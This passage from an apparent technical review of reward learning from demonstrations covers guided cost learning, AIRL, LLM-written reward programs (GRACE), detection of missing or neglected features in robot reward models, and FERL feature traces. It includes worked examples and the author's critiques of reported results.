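In both tests so far, the researchers supplied the distances or the neighbourhoods. In the next test, they gave the network only a raw map of which object is in which cell. It needed more demonstrations than before, but its performance approached the earlier level as their number grew. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a network can learn features from demonstrations alone. However, the network's design helped, because its first two layers combined each cell with its neighbours. A cell's reward could therefore depend only on objects up to two cells away, which is about the range that matters in these worlds. A network for the coffee task would have to find the laptop among everything else in view, without a similar limit on where to look.

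### Guided cost learning

An arm with seven joints has far too many states for a pass over all of them, and its designers may have no exact model of how it moves. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function Z from sampled movements instead. If the robot draws M trajectories from a distribution q, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often each trajectory is sampled, a technique called *importance sampling*. The gradient is the average of ∇R over the demonstrations minus its weighted average over the samples, with weights proportional to exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

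The estimate is correct on average for any q that covers all the trajectories, but it can be very poor with few samples. In the three-path example, Z, the sum of the exponentials of the rewards, is 0.117. Suppose the sampler takes A on 98 per cent of its trips. In two out of three batches of 20 trips, it takes only A, and the estimate of Z is 0.012, about a tenth of the right value. The best sampler draws each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R), but finding it requires the reward that the robot is trying to learn.

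Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward together:

1. The robot runs its current controller and adds the new movements to its samples.
2. The algorithm updates the reward, using the demonstrations and all the samples so far.
3. It improves the controller under the new reward, while keeping some randomness, and returns to the first step.

They also had to add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Without them, the network could keep raising the reward of the demonstrated movements while the estimate of Z stayed low, and the objective often grew without limit. Two penalties restrict the network further. One penalizes abrupt changes in reward from step to step, and the other penalizes drops in reward as a demonstration approaches its goal. The second suits tasks such as inserting a peg, where every step should bring the robot closer to success. It suits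 the coffee task less well, because a person may accept a lower reward partway through to avoid something else.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. They used 20 demonstrations for each arm task and up to 40 for steering. For the peg task, the network had about 16,000 parameters, while the demonstrations contained 2,000 recorded states, 100 from each. Guided cost learning did better than two methods that drew all their samples from a fixed distribution, and drawing more samples generally did not help those methods. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, guided cost learning failed to insert the peg.

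They then taught a real PR2 robot to place a plate in a rack, using 20 human demonstrations, and to pour almonds into a cup, using 30. For new plate positions, new controllers trained from scratch on the learned reward succeeded every time. For new cup positions, controllers trained this way got only 34 per cent of the almonds into the cup, compared with 84.7 per cent when the robot kept updating the reward while practising at the new position.

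Finn and colleagues say the learned reward tends to explain demonstrations of complex movements only locally, which weakens the case for learning a reward instead of copying the demonstrations. The inputs also contained a good deal of human knowledge, such as the gripper's position relative to the target in the plate task. They also tried to learn rewards directly from image pixels, but found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

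### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Another way to avoid computing Z is to train a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the robot's, while the robot learns to act more like the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this to copy behaviour. It doesn't produce a usable reward, because once the robot copies the expert perfectly, the classifier can only give every action a probability of one half.

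Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward inside the classifier. In their method, AIRL, the probability that an action came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π is the robot's current policy and f is a learned function. They train the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The second term rewards randomness, so the policy maximises f plus entropy, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

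When the robot finally matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, which means that f equals log π(a | s). If f can be any function of states and actions, AIRL therefore returns the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust gave as an extreme case. Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the shaping, and g cannot depend on the action. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the world is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are linked as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

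The researchers first tested this on small random worlds with 16 states, where the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on actions reproduced the behaviour but hardly beat random actions once the transitions changed. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl forward on its hind legs and scored 130.3. The policy that GAIL learned by copying the demonstrations scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5, so the learned reward achieved about two fifths of that.

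Fu and colleagues also compared the methods without changing the environment, which they describe as in a sense "testing on the training set". With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only reward scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for the version that could depend on actions. Restricting a reward to states helps it transfer to a changed body, but can therefore make it worse at the original task. The restriction also doesn't identify which inputs the person cares about. If the laptop always stood in the same corner, a state-only reward could penalise the corner rather than the laptop and still fit every trip.

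### Reward programs written by a language model

Language models can write a reward as a short program with named features. Some systems give the model a written description of the task rather than demonstrations. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average reward written this way fails, so their system generates many and chooses among them. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, instead give the language model demonstrations and ask for a reward that explains them.

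GRACE starts with trajectories from an expert and from a random policy. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes a set of Python programs that each take a state and return a number. The system scores each program with AIRL's classification objective, so a good program gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest.

An evolutionary search then improves the programs. It picks a program at random, favoring those with higher scores, and shows the language model its code, some states it scored badly and the values it gave them. The language model returns a revised program, and only the best-scoring programs are kept for the next round. After the search, GRACE can train a policy on the best program, add the resulting trajectories to the non-expert examples and search again. This exposes programs on which a policy can score well without behaving like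 the expert.

GRACE recovered accurate rewards for all 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, from eight expert trajectories per task. Even one trajectory gave results well above chance. An early reward program gave yellow objects the colour code for purple and had no entry for boxes, but the language model had corrected both errors ten rounds later. In these tests, Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a success, which indicated where to look for the goal. For three tasks in an Android clock app, GRACE used between eight and 12 trajectories.

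They also tested GRACE on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average true reward, over five runs, of policies trained with each method. The first column is for policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
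| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE scored much higher on Walker, Ant and Humanoid than GAIL did with 10 trajectories. When GAIL had 200 trajectories, GRACE with GPT-4o led it by only 186 points on Ant, where GAIL's scores had a standard deviation of 674. GAIL with 200 trajectories did better than GRACE on Humanoid, and Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language models struggle with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body. They do not state how many expert trajectories GRACE used on the MuJoCo tasks, so we cannot tell from the table whether it needed fewer than GAIL. On each of these tasks, GRACE also added its own policy's trajectories ten times and made about 2,000 calls to a language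 model.

People can inspect a reward written as a program, and the published reward for Hopper, a one-legged body, shows why they should read the code as well as the comments. It gives a large bonus for forward speed, which is sensible. A comment also describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first two sensor readings, but the code adds those negative values to the reward, which lowers it.

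GRACE gets its features partly from demonstrations and partly from a language model that already has concepts such as doors, keys and timers. The model's training data may also have included text about the benchmarks. On the 17 public BabyAI tasks, policies trained on GRACE's reward programs had success rates at most 0.08 below those of policies trained on the true reward, and some were higher. They could be higher because the programs also rewarded progress, while the true reward came only at the end.

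Sapora and colleagues created three more tasks that the language model could not have seen. On two of them, even policies trained on the true reward almost always failed. On the third, where the agent had to open the door that matched a key, the success rate was 0.35 with GRACE, 0.79 with the true reward, and 0.20 with GAIL using 2,000 trajectories. This task also requires more reasoning than most of the public ones, so GRACE's lower score does not prove that it relied on remembering the public tasks.

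Some of GRACE's programs left out part of what the expert was doing. In a task with two doors, they often ignored the order in which the expert opened them. In another task, they sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping two balls without checking where the balls landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, as does treating everything the learner does as a non-expert example. For the coffee task, a suitable counterexample would be a path over the laptop, marked as wrong. Somebody would have to notice that the robot's reward ignores the laptop before choosing that counterexample.

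## Experiments on detecting missing or neglected features

A robot can sometimes detect on its own that its reward function is missing a feature. If no reward function it can express makes the owner's behaviour look sensible, the owner probably cares about something not on the robot's feature list.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used an early form of this idea in *Should Robots be Obedient?* Their robot receives orders from a person who usually gives good ones, fits weights to the orders by maximum likelihood, and takes the action that ranks highest under those weights. They proved that such a robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights makes that order the best choice. A robot that would refuse the first order is therefore probably missing a feature. The length-only robot, for example, would refuse a first order to take path B, because B never ranks first for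 it. Milli and colleagues also found that robots with missing features obey less often than they should, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obey more often.

### Confidence as a second unknown

Maximum entropy IRL usually fixes the confidence parameter, β, at 1. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer it along with the weights. Let b(θ, β) be the robot's belief before a demonstration τ, which gives a probability to each combination of weights and confidence. The belief afterwards is b′:

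b′(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Here P(τ | θ, β) is the probability that the noisily rational model assigns to the demonstration τ. Restricting θ to length 1 separates β from the scale of the weights, so the weights give the direction of the person's preferences and β gives their strength. The robot raises a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold.

In the three-path example, a robot with both features would infer a β of 3.4, the magnitude of the owner's fitted weight vector. A robot that knows only length can consider just two directions, that the owner likes length or dislikes it. The ten trips fit best with β = 0.15 in the first case and β = 0 in the second, so a threshold of 1 would raise the flag. The update strongly favours these low values. If the owner likes length, the ten trips are about 16 million times less probable with β = 3 than with β = 0.1.

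Low confidence also limits what the robot learns. If only a β of zero can explain a demonstration, the robot's belief about the weights does not change.

### Demonstrations by 12 people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint JACO arm by hand while it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 weight directions and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and estimated the partition function from 1,500 sampled trajectories.

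| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest values of β |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β on avoiding the laptop |
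| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

The first two cases went as the researchers had predicted, and the other two show how the method can fail. From the new starting position, many paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident that these people were protecting the laptop. β can therefore stay high when a known feature absorbs the missing one's weight. Other participants guided the robot away from their bodies but close to the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β. With all 12 combined, the robot still favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people were avoiding the laptop.

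The table case is closer to a false alarm. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and then keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot treated their demonstrations as poor attempts.

### Judging a push by its effort

Updating a belief over every combination of weights and confidence is too slow when a person is pushing the robot and expects it to respond. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a faster method for such corrections, based on how much effort the person uses.

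Let u be the push, measured as torques on the arm's joints. The robot works out how the push would bend the rest of its planned path and what feature counts the bent path would have. It then searches for u\*, the gentlest push that would produce the same counts. A person who meant to change those features should have pushed in roughly that way. With k for the number of dimensions of the push and λ for the cost of effort, the model gives

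log P(u) = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

For example, suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes 3 units down and 0.5 sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the wasted effort is 0.5², or 0.25, and β̂ is 4. Someone who wants the cup further from their body pushes 3 units sideways and, by accident, 1 unit down. The wasted effort is 3², or 9, so β̂ is only 0.11.

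To find out which values count as low, they recorded single pushes from 12 people while the arm followed a fixed path. Each person tried to correct the cup's height, its distance from them or its angle. The researchers then ran the estimate with different feature lists, so that the robot had the relevant feature in some runs and lacked it in others. The estimate was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). From these two sets of estimates, the robot can work out the probability, q, that its features explain a new push. It then updates its weights by

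θ_new = θ + αq (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where α is the step size. Earlier methods in effect set q to 1 and learned fully from every push. When q is near zero, the weights hardly move.

### What the robot did when confidence was low

Another 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the new method and the earlier one. The researchers chose the desired path in advance and showed it to participants, so the study tested how well the robot learned a given preference.

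Regret was the difference in feature counts between the robot's path and the desired one. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001), and the weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, although with 12 participants, a small disadvantage could easily go undetected. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly.

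These ratings are unsurprising, because a robot with low confidence learned less from the push. It avoided spoiling the weights it already had but didn't learn to hold the cup upright. If a robot resumes its old path after someone pushes the cup away from their body, it may repeat what they objected to. Milli and colleagues recommend that a robot become more obedient when it detects a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks it could stop and ask for clarification, and in their 2022 work it asks the person to teach a new feature whenever β̂ falls below a threshold.

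### A missing feature or a clumsy person

A low β might also result from a poor demonstration. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues compared three single demonstrations. A perfect simulated demonstration of a known preference led to the highest β, and a real person's less precise version led to a moderately high one. Both led to the right weights. A perfect demonstration of a preference about a missing feature led to no clear weights and the lowest β. In these examples, ordinary human error lowered β less than a missing feature did, but a clumsier person would have lowered it further.

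β alone cannot separate the two explanations. The length-only robot gets its value of 0.15 entirely from the average length of the ten trips, which is 2.1. Someone who took A three times, B three times and C four times would have the same average and therefore the same β. That person really does choose almost at random, while the owner took B seven times because of the laptop.

The pattern of trips is more informative. In the length-only model, the probability of B is at most one third for any weight and β. A clumsy owner who cared only about length would therefore take B on seven or more of ten trips at most 2 per cent of the time. A robot could run this kind of check alongside its estimate of β.

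The check rules out random clumsiness but not repeated errors. An owner who misjudges distances because they are sitting in a low chair also produces a regular pattern that doesn't fit the robot's model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The people who lowered the cup gradually might have been bad at staying close to the table, or they might have understood "close to the table" as something other than a sum of distances.

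They consider another limitation more serious. The more rewards a robot can express, the more likely one of them is to explain the input, even if a feature is missing. The robot that could learn any function of length, for instance, would not detect the missing feature. More varied demonstrations can expose the mistake, because a wrong reward is unlikely to explain all of them. Estimating β is therefore most useful for robots with few features. A large neural network would need much more data before a low β revealed that a feature was missing.

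### Features the person neglects

The robot may have the right feature while the person pays it no attention. An owner who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright might let it pass at any distance from the laptop, and the robot would infer that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own confidence parameter:

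P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(τ))

The sum runs over the features, and βᵢ describes how consistently the person attends to feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so every value of θᵢ gives the demonstrations the same probability. The robot then can't identify the weight, however many demonstrations it sees. An owner who forgets about the laptop demonstrates the same paths as when it is absent, so the robot can't distinguish them from an owner who doesn't mind coffee passing over it.

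Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), relies on the idea that people control the features they attend to, so those features should vary little between demonstrations. It has four steps:

1. The robot computes the variance of each feature's count across the initial demonstrations.
2. It compares these variances with those of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to each feature. It then picks the set of neglected features that best accounts for what it observed.
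3. It names these features and asks the person for new demonstrations that focus on them.
4. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. For the initial ones, it gives the neglected features a low βᵢ and the others a high βᵢ. For the new ones, it does the opposite.

Each group of demonstrations changes θᵢ in proportion to βᵢ times the difference between the demonstrated and expected feature counts. The new demonstrations therefore mainly determine the weights of the neglected features, and the initial demonstrations mainly determine the other weights.

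Irrelevant features also vary widely, since nobody controls them. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, read a description of the task and remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary. This doesn't help if the owner, unlike most people, doesn't care about the laptop. The robot would still ask them to demonstrate how to handle it, although they have no preference to show. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

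A feature can also have low variance when the person ignored it. If the owner forgot about the laptop and cared a lot about length, they would take A every time. The exposure count would be 1 on every trip, with zero variance, so ASQ would probably infer that the owner had attended to the laptop. ASQ assumes that the features' variances are independent given which features the person attended to, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated.

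### Testing the method in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated a JACO arm carrying coffee across a table. The four features were distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated demonstrator gave 10 initial demonstrations that ignored one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. To score a learned reward, they averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward, then divided by the range of true rewards across all test trajectories. They ran every test with five random seeds.

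When the demonstrator ignored one feature, ASQ did better than asking about features at random, and it came close to a version that was told the ignored feature. The advantage was smallest for height above the table, because demonstrations that handled the other three features well often kept the cup low anyway. ASQ also had an advantage when the demonstrator ignored two features, but the size of the advantage depended on which two. When the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions, ASQ matched or beat the random methods in every condition.

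The simulated demonstrator followed the model ASQ assumes, completely ignoring some features and attending to the others, then swapping the two groups when the robot asked. The variances ASQ used for comparison also came from simulated demonstrators of this kind. Merker and colleagues consider the set-up conservative in one respect, since a real person who focuses on the laptop would probably still take some care to keep the cup upright.

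### Twelve people and a named feature

The researchers then ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. They told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the movement that its current reward favoured. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot needed help with distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

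| Condition | Change in normalized reward | Mean workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| With an explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001), but the changes were small. A gain of 0.021 is about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best test trajectories, and the gap between the explanation and unguided conditions is about 4 per cent. Reward fitting varied from run to run, so the researchers repeated each fit 100 times and used the median. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

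Much of the gain came from how ASQ weighted the demonstrations. The results in the table use feature-specific weighting only for the explanation condition. Without it, the change in that condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is a reasonable argument for using explanations, but the study gives only weak evidence that they improve the demonstrations themselves.

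The demonstrations changed, but not entirely as intended. Participants who heard an explanation usually said that they had emphasised the named feature, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. The average distance from the laptop or person hardly changed. In the task about people, the feature averaged 0.412 without guidance and 0.418 with an explanation, but its standard deviation across participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues attribute this spread to an ambiguous request. Some participants showed a comfortable working distance, and others moved the mug as far away as they could, so two people can attend to the same feature and demonstrate different things. These differences don't directly contradict ASQ's assumption, because ASQ measures variation within one person's demonstrations.

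The robot's explanations were also always correct, because the researchers chose the feature in advance. They combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set, so the robot was not responding to something the participant had neglected. The study therefore tested how people respond to a correct request. The evidence that ASQ can find the right feature comes only from simulation.

### Asking questions instead

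People who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again if the robot asks for another demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the features it considers well taught, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. It then asks the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most, which tend to be about the neglected features.

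In simulation, this raised the normalized reward by 13.0 per cent on average after five questions, compared with a standard method that starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent. Telling the simulated person to consider only the neglected feature helped at first, but the results later declined when there was one neglected feature. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

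In a study with 12 new participants, both the revised starting belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among those who guided the arm by hand in the ASQ study. Overall workload was also lower (17.4 compared with 24.2), but not significantly.

The researchers again told the robot which features were neglected. In simulation, where the robot had to identify them itself, it sometimes flagged a feature that the demonstrations had taught well. It then discarded a useful weight and performed worse until it had asked enough questions to recover the lost information. Neither user study measured how often the robot would make this mistake with real people.

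## Robot-arm experiments: taught features against learning from raw states

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and let a neural network find what was missing, or it can ask its owner to teach the feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) compared these options on a real robot arm, using deep maximum entropy IRL for the first and the paper's own method, FERL, for the second. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the comparison to robots that start with no features.

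### Feature traces

Bobu and colleagues have people teach a feature through *feature traces*, which are sequences of states along which a person steadily lowers the feature's value. Labeling individual states with numbers would take a very large set of labels, and people are unreliable at giving them. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the gripper over the middle of the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. Later traces start at different heights and go in different directions, because repeating the same trace would add little information.

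A trace shows only what "close to the laptop" means. It doesn't demonstrate the task, since the arm delivers no coffee and starts where the owner never wants it to be. It also doesn't show how much being close to the laptop matters compared with taking a longer path.

The method assumes that the feature never rises along a trace, and that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. The second assumption is too strict for some features, so the person can state *relative values*, as percentages of the feature's range. Suppose closeness falls evenly from its maximum at the centre of the laptop to zero at 30 centimetres. A trace that starts 15 centimetres out begins at half the maximum, so the person would enter 50 per cent for its start.

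### From traces to a feature

FERL represents the feature as a neural network, φ(s), and trains it on pairs of states. For any two states, the network's outputs give a probability that the first has the higher value:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

This is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, with the feature in place of the reward. It tolerates an unsteady hand, since it treats a pair in the wrong order as unlikely but not impossible. Training minimises the loss

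L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum runs over *ordered pairs*, in which s comes before s′ on the same trace. This term falls as the network gives earlier states higher values. On its own, it would allow one trace to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.1. The second sum therefore runs over *equivalence pairs*, which pair the starts of two traces or their ends. This second term is smallest when both probabilities are one half, so it pulls all the starts towards one value and all the ends towards another. If a start has a relative value of 50 per cent, the method adds half the feature's range to the network's output for that start before comparing it with the other starts.

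A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. The ten start states form 45 pairs and the ten end states form another 45, for a total of 90 equivalence pairs.

Most of these pairs are redundant if every state on a trace has a higher value than the next one, because the 300 neighbouring pairs then imply the other 4,350. The extra pairs still help when the hand wavers, because two distant states on a trace are more likely to be in the right order than two neighbours.

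The equivalence pairs, by contrast, have too little influence. If two traces end at feature values of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss for that pair is 1.43, barely above the minimum of 1.39. Bobu and colleagues found that training could produce a feature whose starting and ending values differed considerably between traces, because there were so many more ordered pairs. They therefore entered each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the 90 pairs the influence of 4,500, about the same as the ordered pairs.

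Traces record the order of states but not the distances between their values. One owner's discomfort might fall evenly over 30 centimetres, while another's drops sharply at 10. The two owners could give identical traces, so the loss and the network's smoothness would determine the shape of the curve. Relative values can supply some of the missing information because each one fixes a point between the highest and lowest values.

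### Adding the feature to the reward

In the online version of FERL, the robot performs a task with the features it already has. If a push leaves the robot's confidence parameter below 0.1, the robot pauses and asks for traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then updates its weights using the push that it could not explain earlier. In the experiments, each push changed only the weight of the feature it affected most, which was the new feature after a teaching session.

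The offline version starts with an empty list of features. The person teaches each feature in turn, then gives a few demonstrations of the task. The original, linear version of maximum entropy IRL fits one weight per feature.

The update rule in Equation 16 of the 2022 paper subtracts the difference between demonstrated and expected feature counts from the weights, but increasing the likelihood requires adding it. In the three-path example, the first difference was +0.10 for length and −0.23 for exposure to the laptop. Subtracting it would give exposure a weight of +0.23, and the robot would start to seek out the laptop. The online rule has the same minus sign in both papers.

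The weights probably represent costs. The true rewards in the experiments put a weight of +10 on a feature that is highest above the laptop, yet the 2022 paper describes all rewards as negative. If the weights are costs, +0.23 means that exposure is bad, and the minus sign is correct. Anyone who implements the equations as printed, with reward equal to θ · Φ(τ), needs a plus sign instead.

To fit the weights, Bobu and colleagues also used an approximation. They ran a trajectory optimiser to find one best path for each pair of start and goal positions, and used the feature counts of those paths instead of averaging over all paths. With the fitted weights in the three-path example, the best path is B, with a length of 2 and no exposure, while the owner's averages are 2.1 and 0.1. The update would therefore keep changing weights that are already right. The error is small when the demonstrations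 are nearly optimal, as an expert's should be. The deep baseline used the same approximation, so neither method in the comparison was exact maximum entropy IRL.

### An expert teaches six features

Before comparing rewards, Bobu and colleagues checked whether traces produce good features. An expert (someone who knew how the algorithm worked) taught six features by guiding a seven-joint JACO arm by hand.

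| Feature | What it measures | How the expert gave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the gripper above the table | From high up down to the surface |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the middle outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in various places |
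| Proxemics | Closeness to the person, in a zone that reaches three times as far in front as to the sides | From right in front of the person to the edge of the zone |
| Between objects | Closeness to either of two objects or, less strongly, to the line between them | Outwards from an object, or outwards from the line with a stated relative value |

The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, except the moved laptop and the space between objects, which had 40 each. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces and compared their outputs with the true feature values at 10,000 states, drawn uniformly from everywhere the arm could reach. Many of these states were far from any trace. The score was the network's mean squared error divided by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means training gave no improvement.

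With all the data, the errors were far below 1. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. As the number of traces grew, most features improved and the results depended less on which traces were in the sample.

An untrained network is a weak baseline, so the shapes of the learned features are more informative than the scores. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The exception was the feature for the space between two objects, where the network located the objects but missed the finer structure between them. It recovered that structure when the researchers reduced its inputs from 27 numbers to the nine that matter, the coordinates of the gripper and the two objects.

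### One missing feature

The online comparison had three tasks. In each, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop in the first task, height above the table in the second and closeness to the person in the third. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one known feature equally. The other known feature, the cup's angle, had a true weight of zero, to test whether the methods would learn to ignore it.

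The deep baseline received the same known features. A network with two layers of 128 units turned 27 coordinates, for the arm's seven joints and two objects, into a single number, which a final layer combined with the known features. The network therefore had to learn only what those features left out, but it had about 20,000 parameters to fit.

For each task, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations from varied starting positions to varied goals. Some demonstrations concerned only the missing feature, some only the known one and some both. FERL then used up to ten traces, and the baseline used up to ten demonstrations. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces 31, so the baseline received about twice as many states. FERL also needed pushes from the expert to set the weights.

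The researchers used all three usual measures. To measure closeness to the true reward, they rescaled each reward to between 0 and 1 and computed its squared error at the 10,000 test states. To test behaviour, they planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. To measure probability, they used 100 optimal paths and fitted the confidence parameter separately for each model, so that the scale of a reward could not determine the result.

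FERL's learned reward was closer to the true one than the baseline's in all three tasks and with every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, but the baseline's did not fall steadily between one demonstration and ten. The baseline's results also varied more from run to run (p = 0.025). Maps of its learned rewards showed that it had roughly located the laptop or the person, but had not balanced avoiding them well against satisfying the known feature. FERL's paths earned more true reward than the baseline's (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001), and the optimal paths had a higher probability under its model.

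### A reward built from scratch

In the offline comparison, both methods started without any features. The true reward depended on height above the tabletop in the first task, on height and closeness to the laptop in the second, and on both plus closeness to the person in the third. The weights were equal in every task. The table shows the largest amount of data each method received, with the number of states estimated from average lengths of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

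| Task | FERL | States | Deep baseline | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 | 10 demonstrations | 640 |
| Two features | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 |
| Three features | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 |

FERL's rewards were again closer to the true ones overall (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001), most clearly in the two harder tasks. In the one-feature task, the baseline learned a good reward given enough demonstrations, which is unsurprising because height is already one of its 27 inputs.

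The difference in behaviour was much weaker. Across all three tasks, the paths planned with the two methods did not differ significantly in true reward. Bobu and colleagues suspected that this was because the baseline had matched FERL on the one-feature task, so they dropped that task and repeated the test. The difference was then significant (F(1,397) = 5.75). The paper reports p = 0.0097, but this F-value corresponds to about 0.017, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the first result. The probabilities of optimal paths followed the same pattern, with the methods about equal on one feature and FERL ahead on two and three.

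### How large the advantage was

An F-value compares the variation associated with the method to the variation left unexplained. Dividing F by the sum of F and the second number in its brackets gives the share of variation that the choice of method accounts for, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the test.

| Comparison | F | Share due to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, closeness to the true reward | 335.5 | 36% |
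| Online, quality of behaviour | 15.0 | 2.5% |
| Offline, closeness to the true reward | 148.8 | 22% |
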